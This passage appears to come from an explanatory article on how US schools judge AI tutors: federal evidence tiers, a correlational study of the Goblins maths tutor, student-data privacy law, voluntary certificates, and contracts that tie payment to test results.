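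Some of those grant rules do concern learning. The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on school funding, recognises four levels of evidence. The top three require at least one good study that found a significant positive effect. The study can be a randomised experiment, a comparison without random assignment, or a correlational study that controls for differences between students. The fourth requires only a research-based reason to expect a benefit and an effort to study the effects. Federal money for improving struggling schools can pay only for measures that reach one of the top three levels, but much other school spending is not restricted this way.

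The third level is fairly easy to reach. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Such a study could be enough for the third level, but it can't show that Goblins caused the higher scores, because the regular users may have been more motivated. The law also doesn't specify how much a product may change before it needs a new study.

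School purchasing rules deal mostly with privacy. New York's Education Law 2-d, for example, requires companies that receive student data from schools to protect it and restricts what they may do with it. A school's lawyer can check a contract against these requirements without knowing whether the product helps students learn.

Voluntary certificates differ in what they cover. The US nonprofit Digital Promise offers one for responsibly designed AI, which covers topics including transparency, bias and human oversight, and another for products with evidence at the third federal level. Only the second covers results, so a school that sees a certificate on a company's website should check which one it is.

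A school district can require more than any of these rules do. It could tie part of the payment to how students score on a test taken without AI help. Ector County in Texas has already tied part of its payment for online tutoring by human teachers to students' results. The contract for an AI tutor could name the test, the comparison group and the smallest acceptable result, and require the company to report each major update. A company that expects its product to improve learning has little reason to refuse, though a small company may need the district to organise the trial.
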